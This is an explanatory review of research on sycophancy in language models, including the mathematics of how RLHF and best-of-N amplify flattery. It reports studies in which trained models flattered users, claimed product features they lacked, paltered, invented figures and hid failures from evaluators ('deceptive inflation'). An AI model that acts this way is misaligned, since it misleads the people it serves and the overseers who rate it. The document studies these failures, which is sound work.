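Products with a memory feature sometimes add poorly chosen information about the user to a question. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without systems that store facts about users and retrieve them later. Their 1,700 test questions concern 20 users, and the scores measure how well a model avoids overusing what it has stored. Adding memory cut the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Just over half of the questions test whether the model keeps repeating itself, so that range is not a measure of flattery. On the more relevant sycophancy questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting a user's factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 without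 memory to 39 with a simple retrieval system. Its score for refusing to confirm events that were not in its memory fell from 68 to 27.

Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems usually returned something, even for a question unrelated to anything the user had discussed before. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention per token as the question. Attention is the weight a model's internal calculations give to each part of the input, and a high weight does not prove that the text caused the answer. But the finding fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that models rely too heavily on whatever is in the prompt.

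### Warmer, but not always more agreeable

A model can become kinder to a reader without deferring more to the reader's views. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured kindness and deference separately. They drew traits such as age, education and personality at random, had GPT-4o turn them into 500 personas, and gave nine models the same questions with and without a persona. A judge then chose which of the two responses showed more of a given quality. If the persona made no difference, the judge should choose the personalised response half the time.

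When users asked for personal advice, the personalised response was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. Personalisation made the models both gentler and more critical, and they often used the persona's traits to suggest a different explanation of the problem. In moral disputes, the models again became warmer and hedged more, but the persona had no consistent effect on how they assigned responsibility.

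The effect was reversed in debates, where the model first argued for a position and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed with it. In 70.4% of pairs, the response to the user with a persona was more open to that user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role. In their account, an adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses them to avoid conflict.

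The experiment does not establish this explanation, appealing as it is. The researchers classed whole datasets as adviser or peer, rather than asking the same question of both. The datasets also differ in subject, format and what the judge measured. For example, accepting someone's description of their problem differs from being open to their opinion on biofuels.

In a longer test, Qwen3 235B had to defend a position against ten rounds of objections. Telling the model about its opponent did not significantly increase how often it abandoned the position. The rate rose when the opponent also worked invented personal experiences into the objections, but then the arguments differed as well as the person making them.

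A letter doesn't fit neatly into either role. The model is something like an adviser to the charity worker, but it writes to the director as someone making a request. If Kelley and Riedl's account is right, details about the charity worker might make the model more critical of her plan, while details about the director might make the letter more ingratiating. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by supplying the two sets of details separately.

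### Flattery for this reader or for anyone

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to test directly whether models respond to a particular person or to the presence of any profile. They first scored 13 models' resistance to sycophancy out of 100. Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49.0 to 1.2. The judge checked for movement away from a general answer and towards the user's preferences, so some of these falls may be ordinary tailoring.

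The researchers then took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic responses and repeated them under 20 different personalisation conditions. They sorted the queries by how many personas set off the behaviour:

- *Generic*: at least 75% of the personas did. This group made up 57.8% of the queries.
- *Mixed*: an intermediate share did. This group made up 36.7%.
- *Profile-specific*: no more than 25% did. This group made up 5.5%.

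In the sample, models were usually sycophantic towards everybody and seldom towards only one sort of person. The researchers probably exaggerated this pattern by starting with cases in which sycophancy had already occurred. If they first tried each query with a single random profile, a query that causes sycophancy with 18 profiles out of 20 was nine times as likely to enter the sample as one that causes it with two. Queries that cause sycophancy with only a few profiles would then be more common in real use than the 5.5% figure suggests.

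"Generic" also describes when the behaviour occurs, not what the model writes. In a further test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the user's profile, and the response moved to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. In a hypothetical question about whether to rent or buy a home, nearly every profile might push the model off a balanced answer, which would make the query generic. But the model would tell people who like renting that renting is wise, and tell people who like buying that buying is.

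This helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting results. Kelley and Riedl's personas were random and not chosen to relate to the question, yet they made responses warmer. In a closer test of one model, a few demographic facts made it more open to the user's opinion, while neutral text did not. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a mismatched profile hardly increased agreement with bad claims. Models can be warmer toward any person described to them, but endorsing a particular claim seems to require a profile that fits it. Jain and colleagues' unrelated conversations show, however, that much less is enough for some models.

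Models may adjust how much they try to please the reader, as well as the content of their responses. In the debates, personas that seemed to want validation were significantly more likely to get the more open responses.

Models may flatter a reader even without a description of them. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) studied *addressivity*, their term for the quality of being directed at somebody. In small Gemma and Llama models, they found patterns of activity associated with signs of an addressee, such as the chat format or a first-person opinion. Strengthening one such pattern in Gemma 2 9B raised its validation score on moral quarrels from 0.50 to 0.81, and steering it the opposite way lowered the score to 0.41. The interventions did not have this effect on versions of the models that had only been pretrained. The connection between addressivity and validation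 therefore seems to form partly as models learn to answer and satisfy somebody.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to respond to "John" where chat training would normally use the label "user". The model was about as sycophantic towards other names that had not appeared in this training. This is strong evidence that such a model does not need to recognise a particular person before it flatters or gives way. The result does not rule out an effect from describing the person, because a bare name does not indicate rank or opinions. The names also took the user's place in the conversation, whereas the director appears only inside the letter, so it is an open question whether "Dear Director" affects a model in the same way.

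The limited evidence on emails is at least consistent with a general habit. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared emails written by people and by models. The human emails varied widely, and some were curt or dismissive, while the models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic. When models rewrote the human emails, they moved them towards this tone, and the emails furthest from it changed the most.

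A model's habitual praise can look personal when it includes a detail about the recipient. One of Wang and colleagues' invented users, a retired police officer, asked how two measures of national income differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly, then added a comparison with crime statistics "given your background as a retired police officer". The compliment to the director may work in the same way. "Your visionary leadership has changed countless lives in rural communities" sounds personal, but only the word "rural" comes from her website. For the other foundation, a model could replace "in rural communities" with "among older people" and keep the rest. Adding a version of the prompt with a name and no description would help to test this. If the model still praises the director's visionary leadership, that praise does not depend on what it was told about her.

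## How training on approval rewards flattery

A model that praises the director's leadership before it knows anything about her probably learned to do so in training, and a likely source is the stage in which people or other models score its responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this stage makes sycophancy more common. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who tested in-context updating, are a different team. The 2026 paper on RLHF focuses on a user with a false belief, but its mathematics applies to any feature of a response, so the letter to the foundation can serve as the example.

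### How a reward changes the mix of drafts

Before this stage, the model has some probability π₀(y) of writing each possible draft y. A reward model gives each draft a score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average score without moving far from the old ones:

maximise E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E_π[r] is the average score of drafts written with the new probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over those drafts. It is zero if the old and new models are identical and positive otherwise. β is the optimisation strength. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the old model is small, so training raises the average score more.

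The best solution multiplies each draft's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the average weight over the old model's drafts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other solution does better, take logarithms, which gives r = (1/β) · [log(π_β/π₀) + log Z]. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

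(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, when π equals π_β.

Now let g(y) be 1 if a draft flatters the director and 0 if it does not. The average of g is then the share of drafts that flatter. In the new model this average is E₀[g · e^(βr)] / Z, where E₀ means an average over the old model's drafts. Subtracting the old share, E₀[g], gives

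change in share = (E₀[g · e^(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Flattery therefore becomes more common exactly when the flattering drafts tend to get larger weights than the other drafts the model already writes. This can happen even if nobody wants flattery.

With only two groups of drafts, the covariance takes a simpler form. If a share p of the old drafts flatter, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of flattering and plain drafts, then

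change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of flattery by m₁/m₀. Suppose 30% of drafts contain flattery before training, and flattery adds one point to the score of an otherwise equal draft. At β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of e, from 0.43 to 1.16, and the share of drafts with flattery rises to about 54%.

| Extra score for flattery | β | Share of drafts that flatter |
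|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 54% |

Only the product of the gap and β matters here, so strong optimisation can make up for a small gap.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little flattery to amplify if the old model almost never flatters. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely unaffected. But this depends on β. If 1% of the old drafts flatter and flattery earns one extra point, training raises the share to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5.

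When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in share is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average scores. Comparing average scores is therefore enough under weak optimisation. For a gap of 0.2 at β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points, and the exact figure is 4.4.

Under strong optimisation, flattery can become less common even if flattering drafts score higher on average, because the exponential weights favour the highest-scoring drafts. Suppose 30% of drafts are flattering and each scores 1, while 90% of plain drafts score 0 and the other 10% are superb and score 3. Flattering drafts have the higher average, and at β = 0.5 their share rises to 34%. At β = 2 it falls to 7%, because superb plain drafts now make up most of the total.

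### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In *best-of-N selection*, the language model writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Let U(y) be the share of old drafts that score no higher than y. Draft y wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and it could have come up in any of the N places. Ignoring ties, selection therefore multiplies its old probability by N · U(y)^(N−1), and

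change in share = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

If flattering drafts always score higher than plain ones, a plain letter is chosen only when every draft is plain. If each draft has a 30% chance of being flattering, the user gets a flattering letter 76% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.7⁴) and 99.7% of the time with sixteen.

Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so if flattering responses always score higher, a lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points. Real scores also vary with length, fluency and other qualities, and these differences would often outweigh a tiny lead for flattery.

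### How raters' choices become a score

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks y over y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one response over the other. A gap of 1 means raters choose the flattering letter 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means they choose it 55% of the time.

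Letters differ, so Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all *mixed pairs*, which have one response from each group. If the scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference between the groups' average scores. If they can't, the average log-odds must exceed an allowance for the error to guarantee a gap between the groups' average scores.

Flattery can win most comparisons with plain writing and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of flattering letters are tasteful and beat a plain letter 60% of the time, while the other 10% gush and win only 1% of the time. Flattery then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09 because the gushing letters lose so heavily. Very weak optimisation would make flattery slightly rarer. At β = 1, though, its share rises from 30% to about 37%, since training drops the gushing letters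 and keeps the tasteful ones. Raters who reject obvious flattery may therefore select for flattery that is harder to notice.

Raters may favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also favour it because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, but they do not test this.

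They tested whether real reward models have such a gap. For each of several thousand questions that came with a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer, they generated 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models then scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that gave in had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a separate model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

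These reward models scored factual responses higher on most prompts. Whether training on the whole set would increase sycophancy depends on how those prompts balance against the ones where sycophantic responses scored higher. The researchers also told the generating model to be supportive in one condition and accurate in the other, so some of the gap may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

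### A penalty that cancels the gap

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Among models that are sycophantic no more often than the model was before training, they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. Ordinary training produces this chosen model if developers first deduct a fixed amount λ from the score of every sycophantic response.

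The two-group formula gives the size of the deduction. Subtracting λ multiplies the average weight of flattering drafts by e^(−βλ), and their share stays at p only if e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. Hence

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with a one-point gap, λ is 1 at every β. In the example with tasteful and gushing letters, λ is 0.30 at β = 1, even though flattery has the lower average score. Every flattering draft loses the same amount, so their order does not change and training can still improve everything else about them.

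The penalty has limits. It would leave the original 30% of flattering drafts in place. It also needs a reliable detector, and the published version applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone must know that the belief is false. For a letter, the detector would have to recognise praise that the director has not earned, because a blanket deduction for kind words would also punish a deserved thank-you. Strong optimisation also tends to exploit whatever a detector misses. The team proved its result but did not train a model with it. They point to an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

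### How much people really prefer agreement

This effect depends on a preference for more agreeable responses, and people show only a small one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to claims in three large collections of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. They checked how often the preferred response was also the more agreeable one.

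| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Much of this preference is harmless. When users made valid factual claims, agreeing was correct, and the gap was +14.5% in HH-RLHF and +14.2% in Chatbot Arena. The troubling cases are invalid claims about morals and relationships, where the gap was +3.4% in HH-RLHF, +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and −2.3% in Community Alignment. The bias in human feedback therefore varies, and it seems to depend a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge. Even appropriate agreement could cause trouble if a reward model learns from it to score agreement highly in general.

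Other measurements also show small effects. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice and found validation in 38% of the preferred responses and 33% of the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred responses were also somewhat more indirect, but no more likely to accept the user's framing.

The responses in those comparisons differ in many ways at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated flattery by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 opinionated questions, adding agreement and compliments while keeping the rest as similar as possible. One rewritten answer about exercise congratulated the user on an "insightful question". People chose the flattering version about half the time, so flattery gave no advantage on average. But the sample was small, and the compliments were often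 clumsy, so more tasteful ones might do better.

Even a small preference for agreeable responses could have a large effect. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed in agreeableness, and in Community Alignment it won about 52%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to score gaps of roughly 0.35 and 0.1. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are agreeable before training, and β is how strongly training optimizes for the score. The 0.35 gap would raise that share to 38% at β = 1 and 72% at β = 5, while the 0.1 gap would raise it to 32% and 41%.

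These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the effect in a commercial product. The more agreeable responses may have won because they were better written. Developers also stop training early and combine several rewards, some of which favour accuracy, so the relevant gap is in the combined score. A direct test would train a chat model on human choices with and without the pairs that reward agreement, and none of these studies did this.

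### When language models keep the score

Developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges, whose bias toward flattery looks larger. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. An 80% preference means odds of four to one, which in the letter example would raise the share of flattering drafts from 30% to 63% at β = 1. The study's specialised reward models, trained on human comparisons, chose flattery about as often as people did, though not always in the same cases. These LLM judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

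Instructions to a judge can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They asked a Claude model to write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for supportiveness gave credit to responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they had the facts wrong.

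They then trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B separately on each rubric. Training compared several responses to each prompt and made those that scored above average more likely. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% under their opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%. The difference grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, much as the amplification theory would predict. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

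The three-point effect is modest, especially since the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it. But the experiment confirms that a reasonable-sounding instruction can unintentionally reward agreement. A developer who asks a judge to reward "warm, persuasive letters" could create a similar incentive to flatter, although the study did not test letters.

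### Flattery by imitation

Models might also flatter because they imitate human writing. Funding letters are full of thanks and compliments, and a model that has learned to predict such letters can flatter without being rewarded for it. If imitation explained most flattery, models should already flatter before preference training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The models went through pretraining, then *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, and then preference training. This table gives the average share of responses counted as sycophantic on four measures from ELEPHANT, such as validating the user and giving indirect advice.

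| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of SFT. Across this and two other tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This casts doubt on the common assumption that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

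This result does not rule out human approval as a cause, however. Much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already been through preference training. A new model that imitates them may copy flattery that raters had rewarded in them, and Yang and colleagues could not trace it back that far. The pretrained models also needed a different prompt format and sometimes wrote nonsense, which makes the first column less reliable than the others.

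Different kinds of sycophancy may also begin at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. A wrong suggestion placed before the question moved every pretrained model towards the wrong answer, and a professor's suggestion had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. But the pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, "I don't think that's right". Every later version that the researchers could compare gave way more often. Preference training made this worse in some models and better in others.

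Even a "pretrained" model does more than imitate human writing. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions and usually found that the models yielded to opposing opinions before the later training stages. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when developers added instruction-style data towards the end of pretraining. Before that, an opposing opinion made the model abandon an assigned moral verdict 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did, and within 2,000 training steps of the change the difference was 59 points. Later training raised or lowered the average amount of yielding and largely determined which questions a model gave way on, so a model's behaviour can change even when its average stays the same.

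The best evidence that preference training matters comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In their tests, OLMo 3 7B dropped a correct answer under pressure 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training. Yang's team had found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage with a different test of pushback, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

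The training data contained no open examples of caving in. For half of the pairs, developers had labelled a large model's response as better and a small model's as worse, and the large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving in was 35%, and when they swapped the labels it fell to 0.6%. Training the model to imitate the better responses, without the worse ones for contrast, produced less than half of the increase. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

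The study therefore supports the idea that preference training can amplify small differences into a large change in behaviour, as the theory allows. But its labels involved no human approval, and the behaviour was giving in rather than praising, so it doesn't show whether human raters supply the differences that lead to flattery.

None of these comparisons involved letters, so they don't rule out that pretrained models flatter heavily in letters by imitating people. People seldom validate one another when they give advice online, so a model that imitates them faithfully will score low on ELEPHANT, but it will still flatter a funder if it imitates funding letters just as faithfully. Researchers could test this by giving a pretrained model the opening of a funding letter and comparing its compliments with those from later versions of the same model and from human applicants.

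### From the user to the recipient

The amplification formula also applies when g stands for praise of a third person, but evidence of a gap is missing in that case. Every preference result above concerns agreeing with the user or praising them, so the claim that approval training also rewards flattery of the director is an inference.

There are reasons to expect training on approval to make a model flatter a letter's recipient. A rater who stands in for the charity worker wants the letter to succeed and may believe that compliments help. A model might also learn a general habit of warmth from its conversations with users and carry it over into letters. But the rater gets no pleasure from a compliment to somebody else, and may find it embarrassing to send.

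Researchers could settle the matter with the rewriting method of Bharadwaj's team. They would make pairs of letters that differ only in an unearned compliment to the director, ask some people to choose between the letters as the applicant and others as the director, and have reward models and LLM judges score the same pairs. If applicants chose the flattering letter 55% of the time, and the reward model were trained only on their choices, this preference would be enough to produce the gap of 0.2 in the example, whatever the directors preferred.

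## How optimising for a reader's response produces overstatement

Preference training scores drafts by which ones people prefer. A developer can also score them by what readers do next, such as rating a service, buying a product or voting. The covariance argument still applies, so overstatement becomes more common if overstated drafts get larger weights than the others. That depends largely on whether readers can check a claim before responding.

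### Claims that nobody checks in time

Suppose that writing "prevents falls" adds an amount a to the letter's score if the director believes it, and costs an amount b if she finds out that it is unfounded. If she finds out with probability c, the claim raises the average score when

(1 − c) · a > c · b

With a = 1 and b = 4, exaggeration raises the expected score whenever c, the chance of discovery, is below 20%. Only discoveries made before scoring count. If the director approves the grant and learns two years later that the programme prevents no falls, c is zero for the purposes of training.

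Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about evaluators who see only part of what a system did. Let G be the true value of its behaviour and G_obs the value an evaluator would expect from what they saw. The evaluator overestimates the behaviour by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of G_obs. If the resulting behaviour is worse than the best available, it must involve *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the system more than they would if it behaved in the best way, as when a software assistant hides the error message from a failed installation. In overjustification, the system gives up some real value to make a better impression, as a charity might by paying for a glossy report with money meant for its walks.

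Lang and colleagues note, however, that an evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. They call this case unrealistic, though a director who has read hundreds of applications probably partly meets these conditions.

### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the problem in *RLHS* with an online shop experiment, in which a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot has a table of eight features for each product, some marked "not specified", and the customer has to ask about the features. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

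The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 comparisons of how satisfying such conversations were. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the comparisons came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which also played the customer. As training went on, satisfaction rose and the real value of the purchases fell.

Two hundred people then tried chatbots based on Llama 3 8B. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding what to do. When buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on whether they chose to return the product, was 64%. The other chatbot was trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its average rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate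 was 23%. Since the main difference between the chatbots was when the simulated customer gave its rating, the timing probably caused much of the harm.

In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked at what these models had learned to say. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another model judged what the chatbot claimed. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

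| Chatbot's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unknown and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. In one example, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. The original model wrote that the cheapest microwave's specification was unclear on this point, while the trained model claimed that all three had the button.

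Training multiplied the odds of an unsupported claim by about 21 when the feature was unknown and by about 16 when it was absent. A "yes" from the chatbot also became much less informative. In this test, where the three versions were equally common, the share of positive claims that the chatbot's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. Cramér's V, which measures the association between claims and facts from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

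### Measuring indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the idea to language models, arguing that RLHF makes them indifferent to truth because it rewards satisfaction rather than accuracy. This claim is too broad for commercial training, which also rewards correct answers, but it fits the shop well, because the simulated customer could not tell a true "yes" from a false one and so could give both the same rating.

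Liang and colleagues measure indifference with a *Bullshit Index*, which compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when asked directly. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it does not. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

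Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements with y = 1 and y = 0, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, q is the share of statements with y = 1, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model has the following beliefs about the walking programme and could write four different letters:

| Statement | Belief, p | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Letter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
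| Balance improved | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A larger study is feasible | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The programme prevents falls | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It is ready for national use | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correlation, r** | | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.99 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 |

For letter B, the average belief is 0.633 for the three claimed statements and 0.1 for the one unclaimed statement. The standard deviation is 0.354 and q is 0.75, so r = (0.533 / 0.354) · 0.433 = 0.65. Letter D claims exactly the statements the model thinks are false, but its index is as low as honest letter A's. A low index therefore means that claims depend on beliefs, and only the sign of r distinguishes honesty from systematic lying.

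In the shop, training raised the index by 0.285. The trained model claimed much more often that products had certain features, even when its own direct answers gave those features a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model's claims less consistent with its own estimates, rather than making the estimates less accurate.

This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on a crude measure of belief, the probability of the first word of an answer. The researchers acknowledge that this may not capture a model's uncertainty. The direct question also allowed only "yes" or "no", and neither fits well when the information was missing.

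The results for GPT-4o are harder to use. It scored 0.987 on a separate test, but every scenario in that analysis presented a product's drawback as fact. If a model believes nearly all such statements, its beliefs hardly vary and the correlation means little. The paper also prints a correlation of −0.13 beside the score, which under its formula should give an index of 0.87, not 0.987.

### Four ways to mislead a funder

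A model can overstate a product without giving a false "yes". Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The phrases below are invented examples for the charity's letter, and the last column gives the reported increase in each kind after training in the shop.

| Form | Phrase in the letter | What is wrong with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
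| Empty rhetoric | "Together we can walk towards a brighter rural tomorrow." | It sounds inspiring but tells the director nothing. | 39.8% |
| Paltering | "After only three months, participants' balance had improved." | It is true, but hides how small the improvement was. | 57.8% |
| Weasel words | "Many experts believe that programmes like ours may transform ageing." | Nobody could check who the experts are or what they expect. | 26.8% |
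| Unverified claim | "Our programme prevents falls." | The charity never measured falls. | 55.6% |

The researchers then estimated how much each form harmed customers, holding the other three constant. On their scale, an unsuitable purchase scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. Paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, while unverified claims lowered it by 0.58 before and 0.53 after. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect at either stage.

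These associations do not prove that paltering itself became more harmful. But paltering would be a particular problem in letters, because a director who checked every sentence would find nothing false.

The counts are rough. When ten people independently labelled each response, they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18). The LLM judge matched the majority label in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed, so it seems more reliable on obvious examples than on subtle ones.

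The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, training in the shop raised the four forms by 7.9% to 9.9%. The model had mostly learned to oversell products.

Instructing a model to serve two parties with conflicting interests can increase overstatement, even without further training. When researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model writing to a funder's director on a charity's behalf is in a similar position if it must also be honest with the director.

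### Competing for sales, votes and likes

In the shop, the customer was both the user and the recipient. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a case closer to the letter, in which a model writes on behalf of a seller, a politician or an influencer to persuade other people. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

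For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different personas, some of them taken from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader gave its thoughts and chose a version. El and Zou used these responses in two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* (RFT) trains the model to imitate the version that most readers chose, including the reasoning the model wrote before it.
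- *Text feedback* (TFB) does the same, and also trains the model to predict the readers' thoughts about both versions.

They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new sources for each task. GPT-4o checked the texts for problems, including misrepresentation in the sales pitches and, in the other two tasks, invented figures, which the paper calls disinformation. In the table, "gain" is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

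| Model | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social media gain | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 0.91% | – | 5.70% | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen, RFT | +0.08 | 1.43% | +2.41 | 6.97% | +5.44 | 3.97% |
| Qwen, TFB | +0.52 | 1.27% | +3.04 | 7.23% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
| Llama, original | – | 2.28% | – | 5.08% | – | 7.78% |
| Llama, RFT | +6.26 | 2.41% | +4.16 | 6.41% | +2.82 | 6.64% |
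| Llama, TFB | +5.93 | 2.60% | +4.87 | 6.41% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

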